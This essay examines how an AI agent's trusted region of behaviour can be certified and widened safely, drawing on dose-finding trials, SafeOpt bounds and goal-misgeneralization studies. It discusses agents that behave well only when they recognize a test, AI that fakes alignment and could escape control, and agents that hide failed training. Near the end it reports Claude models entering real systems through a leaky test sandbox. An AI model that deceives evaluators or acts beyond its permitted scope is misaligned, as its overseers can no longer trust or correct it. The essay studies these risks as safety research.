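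Most research is now on the alternatives. Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 722 papers in *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* and found that more than 60 percent of those proposing new designs use a model, while fewer than 10 percent use fixed rules like 3+3. Simpler hybrids have also become popular since about 2010. One of them, BOIN, compares the observed rate of side effects with two limits that statisticians calculate beforehand. For a target rate of 30 percent, the usual settings raise the dose if the observed rate is about 24 percent or below and lower it if the rate is about 36 percent or above.

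Hospitals changed much more slowly. Love and colleagues report that model-based designs accounted for 1.6 percent of published phase I trials from 1991 to 2006 and 6.4 percent from 2012 to 2014. In their survey of 79 researchers, 57 percent named lack of training as a barrier and 53 percent named lead investigators' preference for the 3+3 design. In *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* (2013), Jaki, Clive and Weir suggest that 3+3 may survive only because it is easy to explain.

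### Harm that shows up late

Suppose each trip the robot makes across a lawn wears down the cover of a buried cable, and the cable fails a month later. If the operators extend the robot's routes by 10 percent after each day without a reported problem, the routes will be about 17 times their original length when the first cable fails. The operators will have widened the region based on thirty daily reports that could not have revealed the damage.

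Delayed harm is harder to rule out when use is growing, because most runs are recent. If the total number of runs doubles every week and harm takes four weeks to appear, only one run in 16 is old enough for harm to have appeared. Of 10,000 clean runs, only 625 count as evidence. They support 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 210, whereas 10,000 runs with known results would support a limit of about 1 in 3,300.

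Cancer researchers have faced the same problem. Chemotherapy often causes its worst side effects soon after treatment begins, but patients take newer targeted drugs for longer and may react later. *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies* mentions a proposal to monitor for serious side effects beyond the first treatment cycle. The US Food and Drug Administration's Project Optimus, which began in 2021, also asks researchers to consider late and persistent side effects instead of just looking for the highest tolerable dose.

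Longer observation slows trials, so some designs count a patient who is halfway through the observation period without a serious side effect as half a clean result. This works if harm is equally likely at any time in the period. If damage builds up and appears only at the end, good health at the halfway point doesn't show that the dose is safe. *BE-BOIN* uses the wait differently, adding patients at lower doses while accounting for late side effects. An agent could similarly keep working inside its old region until the results from the new one are in. But operators have to know roughly how long harm takes to appear to choose a waiting time.

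### Admission after a probation period

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a probation period for AI agents, mainly to prevent global catastrophe. During probation, an agent may take only a limited number of actions in a row without human involvement. Each permitted action should be harmless in normal circumstances, but a long sequence of them might not be. In the simplest version, an agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are very low-risk. Developers would send a regulator the list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence from shorter sequences.

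Broadly, Osogami calls a behavior acceptable if its risk is low, and strongly acceptable if every behavior within a distance ε of it is also acceptable. An agent may use any behavior within ε of a strongly acceptable one. If it uses a new behavior "for a certain period of time" and no evidence against that behavior appears, the behavior is added to the strongly acceptable ones, and the agent may then try others within ε of it.

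Osogami doesn't say how long the probation period should be or how many runs it should contain. Under the zero-failure rule, with a 5 percent total allowance and a limit of 1 failure in 1,000, extending a sequence from 1 action to 1,000 one action at a time takes 9,898 clean runs per step, or about 9.9 million altogether. If each probation lasts a month, the process takes 83 years. Doubling the length each time passes 1,000 in ten steps, but doubling a sequence is a much bigger change than adding one action. Osogami says slowing the growth of autonomy is intentional.

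Probation also provides the wrong kind of evidence for this step. A strongly acceptable behavior needs a margin, meaning that its neighbors are acceptable too. A clean period shows only that the behavior itself caused no visible harm, and it may have come close to causing harm. Operators would have to measure near misses to learn how large the margin is. The limit of 1 in 1,000 is also far too loose for a global catastrophe, and no one can count such catastrophes in a trial. Osogami presents the proposal as a baseline for further research and as one part of a wider set of rules.

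### When the agent can tell a test from the real thing

The strongest objection to all of these methods is that an agent, unlike a drug or a buried cable, may behave well because it knows someone is testing it. Osogami also raises this possibility and adds that an agent could act harmlessly until a fixed date.

A clean test record is weaker evidence if the agent can recognize tests. Suppose operators think there is a 10 percent chance that their agent is strategic, meaning that it behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test but would exploit a real opportunity. If it recognizes every test, a clean record is equally likely whether or not it is strategic, so after a million clean runs the operators should still think there is a 10 percent chance. If it mistakes 1 test in 1,000 for a real opportunity, 2,995 tests have a 95 percent chance of exposing it. The value of the tests therefore depends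 on how often a strategic agent would mistake them for real opportunities, and operators can't infer that rate from a clean record.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this problem in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He defines a *dangerous input* as a situation in which an AI could escape human control if it tried. Developers can train and test the AI on safe inputs, but they eventually have to rely on it in dangerous ones, where they may not get a chance to correct a failure. Success there is some evidence that their methods work, but each time they move to a new kind of dangerous input, they may again have to get it right on the first try.

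On Carlsmith's account, developers first have to get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, which requires them to judge its behavior correctly. They then have to make sure it isn't faking this behavior to mislead them. Even an honest AI might behave differently when it gets new powers or options, so they also need to know how its behavior carries over to them. Finally, the instructions have to rule out harmful behavior. Carlsmith considers faking the hardest part, and thinks watching behavior may not be enough to detect it in a capable AI that understands its situation.

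Developers can test whether an AI is faking good behavior by giving it a chance to misbehave that seems real but is harmless. Carlsmith doubts that developers can rely on this, because a more capable AI is better at recognizing the test. Training the AI until it stops misbehaving in these tests may also teach it to hide its intentions better, so it is safer to keep some of the tests out of training and use them only to check the result.

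Developers can learn much more from testing an AI on safe changes if it isn't trying to mislead anyone. Carlsmith imagines an AI that has learned not to press a button that would give it extra computing power, but has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins football team. Developers can keep fans of several other teams out of its training, introduce them later, and see whether it still leaves the button alone. If it does, Dolphins fans are unlikely to change its behavior. But a real chance to seize power may differ from every safe change that developers can test. Carlsmith recommends increasing an AI's abilities while it still has only safe options, then testing it again before giving it dangerous ones. Operators therefore shouldn't install a more capable model and widen the trusted region at the same time.

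The methods in which an agent asks a mentor for help face the same objection, since an agent with harmful aims could claim to be certain and never ask. Plaut accepts this but replies that asking for help belongs in training and was never meant as a check on an uncooperative agent. The aim is to build an agent that is unsure of its true objective and so has a reason to ask. This is a fair answer about the method's purpose, but operators would still have to find out whether the training had worked. An agent for which it had failed could hide this by asking for help whenever it recognized a test.

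## How fast the region can grow

When a run can only pass or fail, adding one behavior to the region may take thousands of runs without a failure. The region can grow much faster when the agent measures a safety score, because one reading can certify many behaviors at once. The number of readings needed depends on the safety margin, the noise, how sharply the score can change, how many dimensions the behavior has, and the order in which the agent tries things.

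### What sets the pace

Suppose the campus robot has to certify a straight route across level ground to a clinic 100 metres away. By the margin rule, each reading certifies a further (margin − E)/L metres, where the margin is the score minus the threshold and E is the largest possible error. With E = 0.5, and readings that happen to equal the true scores, the robot needs these numbers of trials:

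| Safety margin | L, per metre | Ground certified per trial | Trials to reach the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2.75 m | 37 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.375 m | 73 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 m | 200 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.05 m | 2,000 |

With a margin of 0.4, a single reading is not enough to certify any further advance. If the errors are random, averaging four readings roughly halves E, and the robot can then advance 7.5 centimetres at a time. It reaches the clinic after about 5,300 readings.

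The number of trials grows rapidly with each added dimension. With the settings in the top row, certifying a whole square 100 metres on a side takes 37 × 37, or 1,369 trials. If the score also depends on a third quantity with the same range, the number is about 51,000. Doubling L doubles the number of trials along a line, but multiplies it by about four in a square and eight in a cube. The order of trials therefore matters, since a robot that only needs to reach the clinic can skip most of the square.

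### The trial bound

The proofs for SafeOpt and its relatives put a limit on how long the region can go without growing. After at most N trials, either the region has grown or the agent has already certified everything it could certify by knowing the scores to within ε. N is the smallest number for which

N/(β²·γ) ≥ C/ε².

The confidence factor β is the number of standard deviations on each side of a prediction. (The papers write β for the square of this factor, so their formula has βγ.) The accuracy ε is the width at which the agent stops measuring a behavior. C is 8/ln(1 + 1/σ²), where σ is the size of the noise. If σ = 0.1, C is about 1.7.

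The remaining quantity, γ, is the most information the agent could get about the safety function from any N readings. If the function has only one unknown number, with a prior variance of 1, then γ = ½·ln(1 + N/σ²). With σ = 0.1, the first reading adds 2.3 units of information and the hundredth adds only 0.005, because by then the agent knows the number quite well. Functions with more independent parts have a larger γ.

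*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that, for the usual kernels, the agent's trials must end. The agent tries a behavior only if its interval is at least ε wide, so the squared widths of N trials add up to at least N·ε². Trials with wider intervals give more information, and the total information can't exceed γ, so the squared widths add up to at most C·β²·γ. Therefore N·ε² ≤ C·β²·γ, and N can't increase indefinitely if β²·γ grows more slowly than N, as it does for these kernels.

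To get actual numbers, suppose the safety score is a weighted sum of several features of a behavior, such as load and speed, and the agent has to learn the weights. With a norm of at most 1 and a 1 percent chance of failure, the formula gives:

| Unknown weights | Noise, σ | Accuracy, ε | Trial bound, N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 18,000 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 85,000 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 6,700 |
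| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 268,000 |

Halving ε multiplies N by 4.7 here. The factor would be four if β and γ stayed the same, but they rise slightly with N.

These bounds are very loose. In the top row, the bound is 18,000 trials. If the agent already trusts one behavior that uses only the first feature at full strength and another that uses only the second, 25 trials of each, or 50 in total, are enough to bring every interval below 0.1. Most of this gap comes from an inequality in the proof that is tight for the first reading but loose for later ones. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the required number of trials changes than for planning an experiment.

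### Why the size of the region matters

N limits the wait until the region next grows, and that growth may add only one behavior. In the older proofs, the count restarts after each growth, so the total depends on how many behaviors the agent can reach. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) gives a bound of this kind, in which C/ε² is multiplied by the number of reachable behaviors. With 1,000 reachable behaviors, the 18,000 in the table becomes about 35 million.

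The 2024 proof by Prajapat and colleagues removes this factor. Information the agent gathered before the region grew still counts afterwards, so one information budget covers the whole process, however finely the designers divide the space. Size still matters indirectly, because a larger region usually contains more to learn and so has a larger γ.

A moving robot also has to travel to each measurement and back, so the total time is at most the number of trials times the longest round trip. If each trip takes two minutes, 18,000 trials take 25 days. The robot can save time by measuring only at the edge of its region, which the proof shows is enough for full exploration. Prajapat and colleagues later proved a similar limit for SageDynX, where the vehicle's dynamics are unknown, using the length of a plan instead of the round trip.

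*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, from September 2026, has a simpler bound for an agent on a grid. Exploration ends after at most

D × |S| × N

moves, where |S| is the number of states, D is the longest of the shortest trusted paths between two states, and N is now the number of nearby readings that brings a state's error down to a chosen level. With the paper's settings for a 40-by-40 map of Mars, an error of 0.1 requires 109 readings. If the rover could cross the whole map freely, D would be 78, so the bound would be 78 × 1,600 × 109, or about 13.6 million moves. An error of 0.09 would require 454 readings. As with CoLSafe, averaging over neighboring states sets a floor on the error, which is 0.08 here.

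This bound is also a worst case, because it ignores that the agent learns about several states from one reading. On this map, the method computed more than ten times faster than the baseline, but it is more cautious and needs more iterations. Its computing time per reading stays constant, while the time to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings, so six times as many readings take 216 times as long. The claim that it certified nearly three times as many safe states is doubtful, because the reported count is 1,979 and the map has only 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe.

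### When the region cannot grow

All these bounds allow for the possibility that the region stops growing while better behavior remains outside it. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, work out what this costs. Suppose that a set of actions has three properties:

- Every action in it is safe.
- Even perfect knowledge of the safety scores inside it would not certify any action outside it.
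- Its best action is worse than the best safe action by some amount c.

An agent that starts with this set and must stay safe loses at least c in every round, or at least c·T over T rounds. Better statistics can't reduce this loss, because the agent may already know everything it can learn inside the set.

The campus robot can reach the clinic by a covered walkway, which takes 10 minutes and is known to be safe, or by a tunnel, which takes 6. The tunnel is either dry or flooded, and the robot can't learn which by using the walkway. If the robot must be safe in both cases, it can never enter the tunnel. If the tunnel is in fact dry, the robot wastes 4 minutes per delivery, or about 67 hours over 1,000 deliveries.

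Allowing a small chance of failure hardly changes this. Suppose the robot may have at most a 5 percent chance of ever entering a flooded tunnel. Before it first enters, it sees the same things whether the tunnel is flooded or dry, so its chance of ever entering a dry tunnel is also at most 5 percent. If the tunnel is dry, the robot's expected waste is therefore still at least 95 percent of the 67 hours.

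A starting region can also be too uninformative to grow. In an example from Sridharan and Yoo, the safety score is a weighted sum of the components of the action, and the only trusted action is zero. The score there is the same whatever the weights are, so the agent learns nothing by measuring it. If the agent instead starts with every action of size up to b, its regret is at most of order (d/b)·√T, up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of components. Halving b doubles this bound.

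Sometimes the way an agent moves limits how far its trusted region can grow. Prajapat and colleagues describe a pendulum that can turn only counter-clockwise. To learn about an obstacle ahead, it has to approach the edge of its trusted region, but by the time it detects the obstacle it can't turn back. Their guarantee of full exploration excludes such systems but covers cars, drones and other machines that can maneuver freely near the edge.

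### What safety costs in linear systems

If the region can grow, the next thing to ask is how much slower a safe learner has to be than one that can try anything. The clearest answers come from linear systems. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, use the example of heating a room. Let x be the number of degrees above or below the target and u the heat added. The next state is

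a·x + b·u + random disturbance,

where a and b are unknown. Each step costs q·x² + r·u², so the controller should keep the room near the target without using much energy.

Even without safety limits, no algorithm can guarantee that its regret grows more slowly than √T. This bound also applies to safe learners in general, because a problem without limits is equivalent to one whose limits are too loose to matter. The bound therefore results from not knowing a and b rather than from the safety limits.

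For several years, it was unclear whether safety constraints increase this regret. The best safe algorithms had regret of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 over a million steps, compared with 1,000 for √T. Schiffer and Janson reached √T for systems with one state variable and one control. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) then gave an algorithm that does so for any number of dimensions. The algorithm finds the policy that would be best if the uncertain dynamics turned out favorably, then scales it back toward doing nothing until the result is verifiably safe.

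Safety limits can speed up learning. If the controller always sets u = −K·x, the next state is (a − bK)·x plus noise, so the data determine a − bK but not a and b separately. When a limit forces the controller to use a different amount of heat, the readings help to separate a and b. In the one-dimensional proof, either the limits affect the controller enough to speed up learning this way, or they are so loose that the problem is nearly the same without them.

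However, both results use weaker definitions of safety than SafeOpt's. Schiffer and Janson limit only the expected next temperature, so a random disturbance can still push the actual temperature outside the limits. Hutchinson and colleagues require each limit to hold with probability at least 1 − δ at each step. With δ = 0.01, that allows an average of up to 10,000 violations of each limit over a million steps. They also assume that doing nothing is stable and leaves some margin.

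Learning can be very quick when there is no noise. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) studies linear systems with n state variables that must stay within a safe region for one step after each trial starts. Its algorithm either learns the exact dynamics from at most n safe trials, which is no more than an n-dimensional system would ordinarily require, or proves that no sequence of safe trials could do so.

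### Exploring only toward the goal

SafeOpt's expansion step gives every part of the edge equal priority. GoOSE, the algorithm in the 2019 paper by Turchetta and colleagues, expands the region only where the task requires it. An ordinary learning algorithm, which need not account for safety, suggests a behavior. If the behavior is trusted, the agent tries it. Otherwise, GoOSE looks for trusted behaviors whose readings could help certify the suggestion or a step on the way to it, and tries the most uncertain of these. If the suggestion proves impossible to certify to within ε, GoOSE removes it from the options and gets another.

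GoOSE also makes fuller use of each reading. Suppose existing readings are enough to certify ten states, each from the one before. The earlier SafeMDP algorithm adds one state per round, but GoOSE repeats the calculation until no more states qualify, so it adds all ten in one round. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* does the same.

On 800 random grid worlds, GoOSE found a safe path to the goal with about 40 percent as many measurements as SafeMDP. On real Martian terrain, with 64 pairs of starts and goals, it needed 30 percent as many measurements as SafeMDP and 12.7 percent as much travel. Another method, SEO, needed only 0.7 percent as much travel as SafeMDP, but it took five times as much computing time and isn't guaranteed to find a path when one exists. These experiments used the shortcut β = 3, so they test GoOSE's speed but not its safety theorem.

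The worst-case bound is no better than for exploring everywhere, since the goal may lie in the last place the agent explores. In practice, the agent can often stop early. In the method of Prajapat and colleagues, the agent compares the best destination already certified safe with the best one that might still prove safe, and stops exploring when the certified one is at least as good.

### Learning from analogous situations

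*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) presents ASE, an algorithm that lets an agent learn about a dangerous action by repeating a harmless one. Someone preparing to walk a tightrope between two tall buildings would similarly practice first on a rope near the ground. ASE relies on two inputs from its designers. The first is a function that matches outcomes in one situation with outcomes in another, so that a step forward on the low rope corresponds to a step forward on the high one. The second is a limit on how much the probabilities of matching outcomes can differ.

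ASE allows for random outcomes, so it must identify every state an action might lead to before taking that action. This is possible only if no outcome is too rare, so the theorem assumes that every possible outcome has at least some known probability τ. If τ is 0.01, it takes 299 tries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a particular outcome at least once. The agent also needs a close analogy for every action on the way back to its trusted region, with outcome probabilities that differ by at most τ/4 in total.

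The researchers tested ASE on a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous cells and on a simple platform game with sand, ice and concrete surfaces. ASE never reached a dangerous state, and it took far fewer poor actions than the other safe methods before settling on a good policy. Three standard algorithms with no safety rule reached between 83 and 5,016 dangerous states on average, even though they could use the same analogies. The proof doesn't explain ASE's speed, because its bound doesn't include the benefit of exploring only toward the goal.

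An analogy lets the agent certify behavior far from anything it has tried, which the margin rule can't do. But someone has to know that the analogy holds. If wind blows between the buildings but not near the ground, perfect practice on the low rope could lead the agent to treat a fatal step as safe.

### Choosing the most informative trial

*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2022) presents ISE, an algorithm that chooses trials by how much they would reveal about which behaviors are safe. ISE pairs each trusted behavior x with every other behavior z and calculates how much a reading at x would reduce, on average, the uncertainty about whether z is safe. It then tries the x from the pair with the largest average reduction. If z is almost certainly safe or almost certainly unsafe, a trial can reveal little more about its safety, even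 if its exact score is very uncertain.

ISE needs neither a Lipschitz constant L nor a grid. In a test on 100 random functions of two variables, it certified at least as much as StageOpt, a version of SafeOpt that explores first and optimizes afterwards, at every value of L tested. StageOpt's speed depended heavily on L. On a function that fell toward a final margin of only 0.05, StageOpt had no expanders when L was too large, and when L was too small it wasted trials in an area that was already clearly safe.

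ISE also identified all the safe controller settings for a simulated pendulum within 50 trials, but it was no faster than StageOpt on a cart-pole task with three settings. SafeOpt's grid becomes hard to use above three dimensions, but ISE still expanded its region in five. In nine and ten dimensions, the researchers kept the calculation manageable by searching along one random line at a time. They also made readings noisier in half of the space. ISE accounted for this noise when choosing trials and found better behavior than the methods based on SafeOpt, which stayed near the start because they ignored it.

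The theory behind ISE is weaker than SafeOpt's. It shows that if the region stops growing, the uncertainty inside it eventually becomes arbitrarily small, but it doesn't bound the number of trials needed to reach the edge of what is safely reachable. The experiments also used β = 2 as a shortcut.

### What can be traded for speed

Operators who want faster growth can accept more failures, but the gain depends heavily on how they do so. Raising the permitted chance of failure from 1 to 10 percent lowers the top figure in the trial-bound table only from about 18,000 to 16,500, because β depends on the square root of the logarithm of that chance. Dropping the requirement that every action be safe has a much bigger effect. Sridharan and Yoo show that if violations only have to be small on average, the agent no longer needs an informative starting region. The robot could enter the tunnel once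 to find out whether it floods. That is acceptable if a flood means having to dry the robot, but not if it means losing it. Their measure adds up the scores over time, so comfortable margins on some days can cancel out violations on others.

A simulator makes failures harmless but doesn't remove the need for data. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) considers a learner that can sample any action in any state and must then return a policy that is exactly safe. In the worst case, to succeed at least two thirds of the time, it needs at least

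c × states × actions / ((1 − discount) × ρ²)

samples, where c is a fixed constant and ρ is the margin by which some policy satisfies the safety limit. With 1,000 states, 4 actions, a discount of 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, this is 4 million times c. Halving the margin makes it 16 million. A computer may produce that many samples overnight, while a real robot might take years, but the resulting policy is only as safe as the simulator is accurate.

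Stronger assumptions, such as a smaller L or linear dynamics, save trials by ruling out possibilities in advance. They are worth making when they come from physics or from data the operators already have. Choosing an assumption because the robot explores too slowly carries the same risk as lowering β until the robot starts to move.

The last option is to use more human time. If an operator spends two hours inspecting the tunnel and finds it dry, the robot makes up that time after 30 deliveries. Human time is less effective for routine growth in a complicated environment, where the number of questions to a mentor can rise almost as fast as the number of steps. People are more useful where the region has stopped growing and something valuable may lie beyond it, because they can find out what the robot could not learn from any number of safe trials.

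## Noticing when the region no longer holds and narrowing it

An operator who inspects a tunnel and finds it dry has certified it only for that day, since it may flood in the spring. The operator may also have inspected the wrong tunnel, or the robot may take a wrong turn into a different one while its map still shows it in the right one.

These failures need different remedies. A robot that leaves its region without noticing needs a better way to detect unfamiliar situations. An approval that a flood can invalidate needs an expiry date. If the operator inspected the wrong tunnel, somebody has to withdraw the approval and everything that relied on it.

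### Leaving the region without noticing

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran to the right-hand wall, sometimes jumping over the coin. It had learned to reach the wall, and it still avoided monsters and gaps as it did so.

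The researchers then let the agent ask for help from a second agent, which they had trained on the altered levels. They used 1,000 levels to compare several rules for when to ask. Five rules measured the agent's uncertainty about its next action. Two others used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns what normal inputs look like. One applied it to the screen and the other to the agent's internal representation of the screen. Every rule was better than never asking, but the uncertainty rules did worse than asking at random, and the anomaly detectors matched it.

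Under the uncertainty rules, the agent mostly asked for help after it had reached the wall and found no coin there, and rarely as it passed the coin. Asking at random probably did better because more of the questions came early, while the helper could still guide the agent to the coin.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports a 2026 follow-up in which the helper takes over for the rest of the level as soon as the agent asks for help. Elaborate detectors, including Deep SVDD, did no better than handing over a random share of levels at the start. Two simple rules did best. Under the first, the agent asks when its most probable action has a low probability, and under the second, it asks with a small fixed probability at every step.

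Suppose that fixed probability is 1 percent. The agent has about a 10 percent chance of asking within 10 steps, 63 percent within 100 and 95 percent within 300. It will probably finish a quick level before it asks, but if it gets stuck at the wall, the level continues until it does ask. The rule therefore amounts to asking for help after a long time without success, and it takes little of the helper's time on levels the agent can finish alone. The same project also used Maze, where a mouse looks for cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes how the game's designers can restrict the cheese to the area around the top-right corner during training. Overall, the simple rule again did better than the elaborate detectors.

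Waiting for a lack of success before asking for help works only because reaching the wrong goal in CoinRun does no harm, as Plaut acknowledges. If the wall were electrified, the agent would usually die before asking. Plaut suggests changing the game in roughly this way to find out which rules still work.

### Why the input can look familiar

A detector compares the current input with earlier ones, so it can miss a change that is small on the screen but reverses what the agent should do. Suppose the screen has 4,096 pixels and the coin covers 16 of them. Moving the coin changes at most 32 pixels, or less than 1 percent. A new background changes most of the screen but doesn't affect the task. The distance test for when an agent should ask a mentor has the same weakness if it measures distance in pixels.

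Examining the agent's internal representation doesn't solve the problem, because training gave the agent no reason to represent the coin. If the representation leaves out the coin, no detector that relies on it can detect that the coin has moved. Trinh and colleagues showed this by training two more systems directly on the altered levels to learn when asking helps. The one that received the screen image asked on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1 percent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 percent without it. It tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay.

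More training levels of the same kind wouldn't help either. "Get the coin" and "go to the wall" earn the same reward in all of them, so the data can't distinguish them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity.

The campus robot could have the same problem if it has always delivered medicine to a nurse at the clinic's front desk, because it may have learned to leave parcels at the desk rather than with the nurse. When the nurse moves to another room, the corridor and desk still look the same, so the robot would leave the medicine where anyone can take it. The operators could have prevented this by moving the nurse around during supervised trials, but only if they had anticipated the problem.

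### Telling an agent when to quit

Language-model agents often have to notice that a request is missing something. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The requests were innocent but incomplete. For example, a user might ask the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access without saying which Alice Smith.

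A language model simulated the tools and steered each task toward situations where mistakes were likely. Another model graded the results from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The researchers compared the standard instructions alone with versions that included one of two additions. The shorter addition told the agent it could quit at any time. The longer one told it that it must quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely.

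The short addition raised safety by 0.17 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. The longer one raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The effect of the longer addition varied a lot between models:

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
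| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The open-weight models gained only about 0.15 in safety and became very slightly more helpful, so the average helpfulness loss of 0.03 understates the loss for the proprietary models.

Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned 72 percent of its tasks and remained almost as helpful as before. Its helpfulness was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with, and Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. The benchmark consists of risky, incomplete requests, so the experiment doesn't show how often these agents would abandon ordinary work. Plaut, who took part in the study, also points out that it had no comparison prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the emphasis on safety may explain much of the gain. An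 instruction to quit when information is missing also can't help an agent that doesn't notice the information is missing.

### When safe ground stops being safe

SafeOpt's bounds can tighten but never loosen, so its trusted region never shrinks. This is correct if the safety function is fixed. But if conditions change, for example because the ground freezes overnight, yesterday's lower bound may be false, and SafeOpt has no step that would remove it.

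The remedy is to limit how fast safety can change over time as well as over distance. Wachi and colleagues did this in ST-SafeMDP, an algorithm for settings such as the Moon's polar regions, where changing light affects a rover's power supply and visibility. In simplified form, a state at distance d from an earlier reading, taken a time τ ago, is safe if

ℓ − L·d − Lₜ·τ ≥ h,

where ℓ is the lower bound from the reading and Lₜ is the most that the score can fall per unit of time.

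Suppose the campus robot's score has a lower bound of 16 at the edge of a lawn, the threshold is 10, and the score can change by at most L = 2 per metre. On a frosty evening, the score can also fall by up to 0.5 per hour. After τ hours, the reading certifies ground up to (6 − 0.5τ)/2 metres away, which is 3 metres at first, 2 metres after 4 hours and 1 metre after 8. At 12 hours, only the spot itself still passes, and its approval lapses immediately afterwards. An approval lasts for its safety margin divided by the maximum rate of decline, so a spot with a lower bound of 11 stays approved for 2 hours.

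This also limits how large the region can get. If each reading has to cover at least a metre in both directions, the robot must repeat it every 8 hours. If a reading takes 10 minutes, including travel, the robot can maintain at most 48 of them, which would cover about 96 metres of path and leave no time for deliveries. In a longer region, approvals would lapse at one end while the robot was renewing them at the other.

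*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) adapts SafeOpt on the same principle. At each step, its algorithm, TVSafeOpt, widens every old interval by the most the function could have changed, then combines it with the new data. It also subtracts an allowance for further change when it decides which behaviors are safe. With probability at least 1 − δ, every behavior in the region is safe at every step, given SafeOpt's usual assumptions and a valid limit on the change per step. TVSafeOpt is guaranteed to find a near-best behavior only while the problem has stopped changing. In a case study with gas compressors, it stayed within the safety limits.

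Both methods rely on knowing the rate of change, and a wrong rate causes the same kind of problems as a wrong L. If the assumed rate is too high, the region empties unnecessarily, and if it is too low, false approvals stay in force. Wachi and colleagues also exclude hazards that emerge suddenly between one step and the next, so their method would not handle a burst pipe. Another approach waits for a detector to report a change and then starts again from a backup policy, but Li and colleagues object that the detector may not trigger reliably. An assumed rate is of little use for software, where safety usually changes in jumps, so approvals that lapse when a relevant file changes are a better fit.

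### A region that shrinks around the agent

If no behavior passes the safety test, TVSafeOpt stops. That may be acceptable if the operators can switch the machine off, but it doesn't help a robot on ground that has just lost its approval.

Suppose the robot is in cell D, at the end of a riverside path that leads back through C and B to its depot, which is always safe. It can move one cell per step. The river is rising, and the scores on the path can fall by up to 1 per step, so the lowest scores that the evidence allows are:

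| Step | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 12 | 14 |
| 1 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 9 |

With a threshold of 10, the robot must leave D by step 1. It then reaches C at step 2 and B at step 3, just before each lapses, and gets to the depot at step 4. If it waits until step 2 to leave, C will have lapsed by the time it arrives. The robot can stay at D until step 4, but then it has no permitted action, because staying and moving both lead to uncertified ground.

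The usual return test checks whether the agent can get back to states it trusted earlier, but those states may no longer be safe. Wachi and colleagues instead require that the agent can get from each state to one that will be safe at the next step. The exact condition is circular because the region at each step depends on the region at the next. They therefore approximate the next region with the states that existing readings show will be safe even after the worst possible change.

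This test covers only the next step. At steps 2 and 3, D still passes because the robot can stay there for one more step, even though it can no longer get home. ST-SafeMDP also chooses destinations that keep as many states certified as possible if future readings turn out badly, which makes such traps less likely but doesn't rule them out. A stricter test would check each cell on the route home at the time the robot would reach it.

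### When the approval rested on a false premise

Some trusted regions are wrong from the day people approve them. In a series of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic asked its Claude models to break into a fictional target and told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor the partner that built the tests knew this until a July review of the records. The review found three incidents in which a model had entered a real organization's systems, and Anthropic identified a fourth in August.

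The prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope, so the trusted region was in effect everything a model could reach. That would have been safe in a sealed test environment, but this one wasn't sealed, so nothing kept the models away from real systems.

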